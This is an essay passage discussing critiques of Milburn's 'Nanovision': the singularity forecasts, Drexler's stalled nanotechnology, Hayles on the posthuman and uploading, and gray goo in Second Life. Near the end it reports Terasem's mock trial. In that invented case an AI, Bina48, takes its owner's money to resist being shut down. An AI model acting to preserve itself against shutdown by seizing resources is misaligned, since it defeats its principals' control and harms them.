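Her other complaint is harder to answer. She wanted cases from actual research to show nanovision in practice, and she thought they might reveal several nanovisions. Milburn allows at the end of his introduction that there may be more than one, and he discusses laboratory images and articles at length. But he doesn't follow a research group to find out whether its members see their work this way, so readers can't tell whether nanovision is common among nanotechnologists in general or mainly among those who write about the field's future.

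### Markets, fiction and a circular argument

Raulerson likes the book more than Tomomitsu does, and his doubts are mostly about politics. He first discusses the extropians' reasoning, which he finds circular. They assume that technology must keep accelerating, infer a singularity from that, and then treat the singularity as the goal that shows why technology must accelerate. He thinks Milburn describes this circle "exquisitely", but he worries that the second chapter makes it look romantic by opening with Arthur C. Clarke's maxim that one finds the limits of the possible only by venturing past them.

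An epigraph is weak evidence that Milburn approves. The charge of circular reasoning fits the forecasters who treat progress as a law of history, but it does not fit them all. Vinge, for example, reasoned from the record of computer hardware and said what would count against his forecast.

Raulerson points out that the extropians thought progress was inevitable because markets drive it, and that More's Extropy Institute wanted to keep governments and critics out of the way. Their claim that progress was inevitable was therefore a political position as well as a forecast. Milburn cites More, Moravec and Kurzweil without examining these assumptions. Raulerson suggests reading nanovision beside Karl Marx, who wrote that for the capitalist world market "every limit appears as a barrier to be overcome". Marx's statement is very close to Milburn's definition, but it also explains why anyone would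 keep setting limits in order to break them, which Milburn does not.

Milburn's introduction mentions products whose selling point is the prefix "nano", such as "nano energy underclothes". But he treats selling as a matter of rhetoric and says little about who profits or what the extropians wanted the law to permit.

Raulerson also worries about what is left for novelists to do. If Drexler's institute already writes science fiction, he asks, "what is the point of a Neal Stephenson novel?" If fiction is part of the process of invention, novelists can't use it to judge that process from outside. Milburn could have answered with López's contrast between novelists and forecasters, but that would restore part of the boundary between science and science fiction that he set out to remove.

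### One singularity or three

Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, read mainly American transhumanist writing from the 1960s onward, on cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence, and found three stories about the posthuman future rather than the single shared story assumed in the argument so far. The three differ over who or what brings that future about, and each draws on a different strand of postwar liberalism.

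- In the Promethean future, individuals use technology to remake themselves, and their liberty to do so has no limit.
- In the spontaneous future, nobody is in charge. Markets gather and order scattered knowledge, and change emerges from that.
- In the scalar future, people add up everyone's interests rationally over the very long term, and act on the total.

Taillandier also finds that these three futures partly conflict. They differ in how well they fit Milburn's claim that forecasters combine certainty with blindness. The spontaneous future fits best, because if progress comes from millions of uncoordinated decisions, one can believe both that it will arrive and that no single mind could foresee its form. The scalar future fits badly, because weighing long-term interests would have little point if the outcome were already settled or nobody could say anything about it.

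However, Taillandier concludes that transhumanists in general imagine the transition as both continuous with the present and radically different from it, which is roughly the tension Milburn starts from. His conceptual singularity probably describes something these writers share, but the inevitability he stresses seems to belong more to the extropians and Kurzweil than to transhumanism as a whole.

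### How the forecast has fared

Some of the dates Kurzweil predicted have now arrived. In *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay on Soft Machines written twenty years after *The Singularity Is Near*, Jones recalls that Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, shortly before the artificial intelligence he forecast for 2029. The singularity depends on both, because intelligent machines could design new bodies and materials, but something would still have to make them. Kurzweil relied on Drexler's assemblers for that, as he did for uploading.

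In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of a book by Adam Becker, Jones puts progress since 2005 towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology at "close to zero". He considers three explanations.

Drexler's supporters tend to blame politics, saying that a conservative scientific establishment in the United States blocked the work. One of them, Josh Hall, thinks a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough. Jones finds the political explanation unconvincing because proving a Nobel laureate wrong would greatly help a young scientist's career, and an American quarrel couldn't have stopped laboratories in China, Korea or Europe. He does think that American scientists treated Drexler unfairly.

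A second explanation is that the engineering was harder than it looked on paper. Jones listed six practical obstacles in 2005 and sees little progress on them. The third is that Drexler learned the wrong lesson from the living cell. The cell proves that molecular machines can exist, but it doesn't work like a small factory. At that scale and in water, molecules jostle constantly, surfaces stick together, and viscosity matters far more than inertia. Cells exploit these conditions with parts that assemble themselves and molecules that change shape. The successes Jones cites are closer to the cell than to the factory: Ned Seeman's DNA structures, the molecular motors for which Ben Feringa shared a 2016 Nobel Prize, and the particles that carried messenger RNA in covid vaccines.

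Jones has a stake in this, since he was already arguing for the biological route at a Foresight Institute meeting in 2005. The absence of assemblers doesn't settle which of his last two explanations is right, but it is strong evidence against the timetable.

By contrast, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics by December 2026. They were also often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and writing most of the leading laboratories' code. AI that writes code for its own successors is an early part of the loop that Good and Vinge described.

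Whether this puts Kurzweil's 2029 forecast on schedule depends partly on how artificial general intelligence is defined. Jones notes that a decade ago most people who discussed it meant a machine with some kind of consciousness and its own purposes, but a common definition in Silicon Valley now requires only that a machine can do any economically productive activity.

Many in Silicon Valley expect AI to deliver the nanotechnology that hasn't yet arrived, too. Jones replies that this would be plausible if politics had been the only obstacle, but that if the design itself is mistaken, "it's not clear that AI will help". A capable enough AI might find a better design, but it would then reach atomic manufacturing by a route that Drexler didn't propose.

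In the texts Milburn read, nanotechnology created the limit beyond which nobody could see. Now AI creates that limit, and people expect to find nanotechnology on the other side, among other things. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) calls AI "a science fictional idea", partly because its builders are trying to reproduce something that nobody really understands in humans. Finn's subtitle, "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer", expresses the same point about markets as Raulerson.

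### Milburn on artificial intelligence

Milburn's own recent work on AI takes a different approach. In May 2024, at the University of California Humanities Research Institute's conference *The AI Paradigm*, he gave a talk titled "Love Is Real: What Chuck Tingle Can Teach Us About Generative AI". Tingle is a pseudonymous writer of absurdist erotica.

In *Inappropriate AI*, an essay in the series that followed, Milburn and Rita Raley (University of California, Santa Barbara) call AI systems "appropriation machines" and urge universities to embrace "the radical potential of 'inappropriate AI'". According to Jaimey Fisher's *Introduction* to the series, Milburn and Raley argue that universities permit "appropriate" uses of AI without saying what the word means, and pay to license systems that companies built from the universities' own research and writing.

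Milburn also directs the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Experimental Futures at UC Davis. In an unsigned statement, the centre says that current ways of imagining AI "seem caught" between extremes such as "utopia and apocalypse", and asks, "how can we imagine otherwise?"

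## The remaking of body and mind

In the forecasts Milburn studied, people get past the singularity by changing themselves, either putting machines in their blood or moving their minds into computers. Milburn calls such people posthuman, but he also uses the word for readers with unaltered bodies. Much of the disagreement about this part of his work comes from his using the word in both senses.

### Two senses of "posthuman"

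Transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean a being with more than human abilities, and one can measure progress towards it by counting replaced body parts. Kurzweil (2002), in *We Are Becoming Cyborgs*, published the same year as Milburn's essay, listed the hips, knees, heart valves and other parts that surgeons could already replace, and predicted that "we will become more nonbiological than biological".

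In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) uses "posthuman" to mean the end of a particular idea of the self. She takes her description of that idea from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who wrote that liberal thinkers pictured the individual as the owner of his own person and abilities, "owing nothing to society for them". Such a person has a will clearly separate from everyone else's. Hayles argues that cybernetics and cognitive science replaced this idea with that of a self made of many parts with no definite edge. She catches herself saying that her "sleep agent" wants to rest while her "food agent" wants to go to the store. Since this sense of the word concerns how people understand themselves, "even a biologically unaltered *Homo sapiens* counts as posthuman".

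Milburn uses the transhumanist sense of "posthuman" when he reports what Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil expect engineers to build. He generally uses Hayles's sense when he draws his own conclusions. In a passage that Vector reprinted, he writes that "nanologic", his word for nanotechnology's way of reasoning, "demands that we think outside the realms of the human and humanism". In the next sentence he writes that nanologic "makes our bodies cyborg", which could mean either that our bodies are rebuilt or that we come to think differently about the bodies we already have.

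### Hayles on the mind without a body

Hayles began her book after reading about Moravec's robot surgeon, "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She wondered how anyone could expect a mind to stay the same in an entirely different medium. She traces this expectation to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information as something distinct from whatever carries it, which let engineers measure a message regardless of whether it went by wire or radio. People could then imagine information as a bodiless fluid that flows unchanged from one container to another. By the 1950s Wiener was proposing that one could, in theory, telegraph a human being.

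Hayles disagrees, arguing that the particular character of thought depends on the body that does the thinking. She doesn't want the old liberal self back, because it too "possessed a body" without being one. In her view, people who treat the body as the first tool they learned to operate will see replacing it as a small step. She hopes for a version of the posthuman that "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being".

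Hayles's objection works better against the general idea of a bodiless mind than against Moravec. *Everybody has No Body* (2009), a blogger's notes on Hayles, quotes the passage in which Moravec compares two views of personal identity. On the body-identity view, a person survives only if the same bodily material does. Moravec prefers pattern-identity, on which a person is the pattern and process "going on in my head and body". He concludes, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He therefore counts the body's activity as part of the person, and could answer Hayles by proposing to simulate the glands and gut along with the brain. He denies only that the process has to run in flesh. Hayles explains the origin of his view, but that can't show it is false.

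She also leaves out Moravec's best argument, which depends on the patient staying awake throughout the operation and being able to compare the living tissue with its simulation. In her retelling, the patient "wakens" afterward. But the comparison proves less than Moravec hoped, because if a program reproduces everything the tissue does to the rest of the brain, the patient will report no difference even if something has been lost.

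### Matter and uploading

Raulerson reads *Nanovision* as an answer to Hayles, who had called for ways to keep the body in accounts of the posthuman. In the cyberspace fiction of the 1980s and 1990s, characters left their bodies at the keyboard. Milburn argues that nanotechnology reverses this. In its scenarios "matter profoundly matters", because every change requires moving atoms.

Uploading by destructive scan is a good test of the difference. On the pattern view, the patient survives in the copy even though the scan has taken the brain apart. Supporters point out that living bodies constantly replace their own molecules. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* says, "We are being imperfectly copied, all the time, at the molecular scale." The foundation adds that a person with a cochlear implant already has a small part of the self in technological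 form.

The first point shows that nobody's survival depends on keeping particular atoms. But a body replaces its molecules a few at a time while it goes on working, whereas a destructive scan stops the brain working before anything replaces it. The implant is a weaker example, because it sends signals to the auditory nerve and the brain still has to interpret them. Copying raises another problem, because if two computers run the same scan, two people wake up with an equal claim to be the patient, and they soon begin to differ. Destroying the original brain doesn't settle which of them the patient became.

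Milburn's stress on matter also raises the question of how much detail the pattern must include. If the wiring between neurons is enough, a scanner can ignore most of the atoms in the brain. If thinking also depends on the chemistry inside each cell and on hormones made outside the brain, the pattern must describe a whole living body.

An upload would also exist physically. *Pattern Identity*, a critical essay on uploading, quotes a 1994 forecast by the economist Robin Hanson in which billions of uploads share one high-rise, "if enough power and cooling were available". Some of them live among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day. These people would not be disembodied, because they would have exchanged one body for another.

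An assembler would build with whatever atoms it had, and one carbon atom is as good as another, which gives no reason to think that flesh matters. In *The inorganic open*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, Brown observes that nanotechnologists study how living things sense and respond in order to reproduce this behaviour in polymers and other non-living materials. Such research, he writes, relies on a "decoupling" of a way of being from any particular chemistry. Hayles objected to much the same separation in Moravec's work. *Scientific American* described it in fiction, where nanotechnology arrived just after cyberpunk and meant that "it is not just virtual reality that is programmable".

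Milburn is right that the forecasts need matter, but the forecasters want it to behave like software, so their reliance on matter answers only half of Hayles's complaint. Richard Jones takes matter more seriously when he argues that a cell doesn't work like a small factory, and on his blog Soft Machines he applies this point to Kurzweil's brain-reading nanobots.

### "We have already become posthuman"

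Late in the essay Milburn writes that "we have already become posthuman", even though working nanotechnology doesn't yet exist. His argument is roughly that to be human, in the sense that concerns him, is to understand oneself as a bounded self in a body with fixed limits. Nanotechnology's scenarios, hopeful or terrible, present that body as an arrangement of atoms that machines could change. People who absorb these scenarios begin to think of their own bodies this way now, and so have already stopped being human in that sense.

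The argument relies most on its last step, which Hayles had already supplied: "People become posthuman because they think they are posthuman." Her prologue ends by telling a reader at a computer, "you have already become posthuman". But her reader is exchanging messages through a computer that exists, and it affects what the reader can find out about the people at the other end, whereas Milburn's reader has only read about assemblers.

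Vector's reviewer objected to the present tense, asking how nanotechnology could already have changed anyone if, as Milburn had argued, it was still science fiction. The reviewer joked that the essay must itself be science fiction. Milburn's claims don't contradict each other if "posthuman" is used in Hayles's sense, since imagining something can change a person. Someone who stops believing in an afterlife, for example, may live differently whether or not there is one. But Milburn also says that nanologic "redefines our material experiences", and a claim about experience needs more than a new idea. The reviewer is right that Milburn moves here from saying that people imagine a change to saying that they undergo it.

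The word "we" is a bigger problem, because Milburn uses texts as evidence without asking how their readers see themselves. Hayles was more careful. Her own "we" was partly a joke about magazines such as *Mondo 2000*, which wrote as if everyone were becoming posthuman when the change affected "only a small fraction of the world's population". She also thought that the old and new ideas of the self existed side by side. But she could be as blunt as Milburn. *Posthuman Pleasures*, Weiss's review of her book, quotes her statement that "posthumanity is already here" and that the open question is "what kind of posthumans we will be".

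### Gray goo, disintegration and love

The second half of *Nanovision* is about how frightening it would be to lose the boundaries of the self, though that may sound like a liberation. Milburn's chapter on gray goo has "abjection" in its title, the theorist Julia Kristeva's word for the revulsion people feel at things that blur the line between self and not-self, such as blood or a corpse. Goo would consume a person as raw material like any other. For Milburn, this loss of control stands for the dissolution of "the human subject as contained within its skin". His examples include Ian McDonald's novel *Evolution's Shore* (1995), in which goo from another planet devours parts of Africa.

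The chapter also describes how advocates reduced the sense of threat by presenting nanotechnology as a hard science that people could control. In *Nanotechnology and Homeland Security* (2004), Mark and Daniel Ratner offer it as protection against terrorism, toxic spills and earthquakes.

Milburn's explanation of the horror accounts for stories that linger over melting bodies better than a simpler one, which is that people fear a creation that stops obeying. Scientific American called runaway nanobots "a new wrinkle on the old golem/Frankenstein myth", and a golem is frightening for that reason. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), a researcher injects himself with intelligent cells he has engineered. They rebuild him from inside, then spread and dissolve most of the people in North America into a living mass. The cells preserve many of those people's minds, so the novel is both a horror story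 and an uploading story.

Milburn calls such an episode a "scene of disintegration", in which something opens a human body and takes it apart, down to its atoms. The book's comparison of nanoscience with splatterpunk suits Moravec's surgeon, who calmly empties a patient's skull. Hayles made the operation gruesome just by describing it as "cranial liposuction". The comparison suits laboratory work much less well, since most nanoscientists make materials and instruments and do not work on bodies. Raulerson found Milburn's use of the horror fiction precise, but thought it fit awkwardly with the theory in the first half of the book.

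Milburn ends by proposing love as a way through the horror. He means "an opening, an unpacking" of the self that lets it meet what is different from it, here both the machine and whatever the person would become. In the fiction he draws on, people who give up their bodies without resisting come to know the machines that take them apart.

The idea of love is hard to apply to gray goo. Love normally assumes that the other party can respond and that the lover was free to refuse, and neither is true of goo. Love is easier to imagine with Bear's cells, which learn to talk to the people they live in.

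Jennifer Tomomitsu, who wanted more cases from research in the book, thought that this love was "not open enough". Opening oneself implies having been closed, so Milburn's proposal assumes the bounded self that he says is ending. She preferred Donna Haraway's phrase "becoming with", from *When Species Meet* (2008). Haraway holds that humans and other things have been shaping each other all along, rather than existing separately before they meet. On this view, molecular machines would make an old entanglement more obvious, and nobody would need to surrender to them.

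Haraway's point is sound biology, since every human body is full of bacteria and exchanges atoms with its surroundings at each breath. But a body controls much of that exchange and couldn't survive disassembly, so her point gives no reason to fear goo less. It is a stronger objection to the claim that we have become posthuman, because nobody can have stopped being a bounded self if nobody ever was one. Milburn could reply that people used to believe they were bounded and no longer do, but he would then need evidence about what people believe.

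### Gray goo in Second Life

His article on online worlds, *Atoms and Avatars*, comes closest to such evidence. In it, Milburn (2008) argues that people in those worlds were already living with a nanotechnology that doesn't exist. His main example is Second Life, which Linden Lab opened in June 2003 and which had over two million active accounts when he wrote. Its users, or "residents", move around as animated figures called avatars and build almost everything they see from simple shapes called prims. The official guide compares prims to "unsplittable atoms", and Cory Ondrejka, Linden Lab's former chief technical officer, called this principle "atomistic construction".

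Some of Second Life's links to nanotechnology were deliberate. Britain's National Physical Laboratory founded a Nanotechnology Island there in 2007, where visitors could use a device that assembled models of molecules one atom at a time, from real data on bond angles. Others depend on interpretation. Philip Rosedale, who created Second Life, told residents that "you are the engines of creation", which Milburn takes as an echo of Drexler's title. Ondrejka, however, mentioned nanotechnology mainly as a contrast. He wrote that building with real atoms is "expensive, difficult, and potentially risky", so the company designed blocks that suited people. Milburn believes that residents absorb nanotechnology's ideas by building this way, though he accepts that most don't realise it.

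The same tools let residents write objects that copied themselves. From 2005, vandals used such objects to overload the servers. Linden Lab called them "grey goo", because they could consume all the server capacity in Second Life as runaway nanomachines might consume all the matter on Earth. By then most nanoscientists, including Drexler, had publicly dismissed the original scenario as implausible. The company added a "grey goo fence" to stop objects that copied themselves too fast, but the vandals kept finding ways round it.

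One of the largest attacks came on 19 November 2006 and infected all of Linden Lab's more than 2,700 servers. The attack used gold rings from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. When a resident touched one, it chimed and began to multiply, and rings soon covered the ground, the buildings and the night sky. The company announced the attack at 2:44 p.m. Pacific time, shut out everyone except its staff to finish cleaning up, and reopened at 3:18.

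Residents filled the company's blog with comments. One asked what grey goo was. Another was relieved that the rings hadn't infected his own avatar, and a third couldn't wait to see what would happen next. The most common reaction was anger, often about lost business or payments that hadn't registered. A week later Akela Talamasca, who had missed the attack, watched a video of it and reported "a visceral shudder of horror". It reminded her of the 1978 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. She ended with a note to herself to learn to build.

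From this Milburn concludes that even residents who had never heard of grey goo "now know what it feels like". They had real feelings about a real event, and some lost real money. But the angry comments he quotes are about slow service, missed meetings and a half-built shop, the complaints one would expect after any server failure. Most residents would probably have felt the same if Linden Lab had called the rings a worm. Talamasca is a better example, although alien pods frightened her more than nanotechnology did. Residents could learn from the rings how quickly unchecked copying uses up a shared resource, which applies equally to molecules and software.

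Milburn connects the rings to laboratories through a gene called Sonic hedgehog, which Harvard geneticists named after the game in 1993. Other researchers later proposed treating Parkinson's disease by using nanoparticles to deliver the gene's products to the brain. He admits the name began as a whim, but he thinks such borrowings tie gamers and molecular biologists into one culture. His broadest conclusion is that virtual worlds are laboratories with millions of participants and "open the sciences to democracy". Residents could try out a scientific idea without asking an expert, but democracy would also require their views to affect what scientists do, and he gives no example of that. His 2015 book extends the approach and, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Mondo Nano by Colin Milburn*, also examines "nano-suits" for soldiers in games and in military research.

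### Immortality at Terasem

One of the Second Life islands on Milburn's list belonged to Terasem, a transhumanist group that held a yearly workshop on nanotechnology there. The anthropologist Abou Farman met the group in person. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* (Farman, 2019) describes a mock trial that Terasem held on 10 December 2007, in which a real judge heard an invented case. In the case, a veteran with an artificial arm buys an artificial intelligence called Bina48 to help him operate the arm, and together they win ten million dollars in an online game. When Bina48 discovers that he plans to shut it down, it moves the money to its own PayPal account, and he sues.

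The expert witnesses included Marvin Minsky, Max More and William Sims Bainbridge, who had co-edited the government's convergence report. The audience cheered when the judge declared Bina48 a legal person, and Farman noticed that nobody seemed concerned about the veteran.

Milburn infers people's beliefs from their writing, whereas Farman could watch believers prepare for a future they expected to live in. They treated uploaded and artificial minds as a practical problem for lawyers and doctors. One cryonics researcher told Farman, "The key to immortality is freeing our minds from our bodies", then added, "I might be liquid diamond or something like that." Diamond is matter, so this researcher wanted to escape only from flesh. That differs from Gnosticism, the ancient belief that the soul should escape the material world, although *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, an essay on transhumanism, compares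 such hopes to it. Farman explains that transhumanists regard both mind and matter as information, so in their view a person can change materials and still be the same person.

This fits what Milburn says about matter, but it counts against his view that nanotechnology's visions do away with the bounded self. The judge recognised Bina48 as a person with autonomy and awareness after it defended its life by taking control of some property. Although it is made of silicon, it closely resembles Macpherson's individual who owns himself. Hayles had seen the same tendency in Wiener, who wanted to extend the liberal idea of the self to machines, not overturn it. Terasem's members are unusually committed, and other transhumanists may care less about legal personhood. But people who hope to live for ever as themselves would probably regard the loving dissolution of the self that Milburn describes as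 a form of death.
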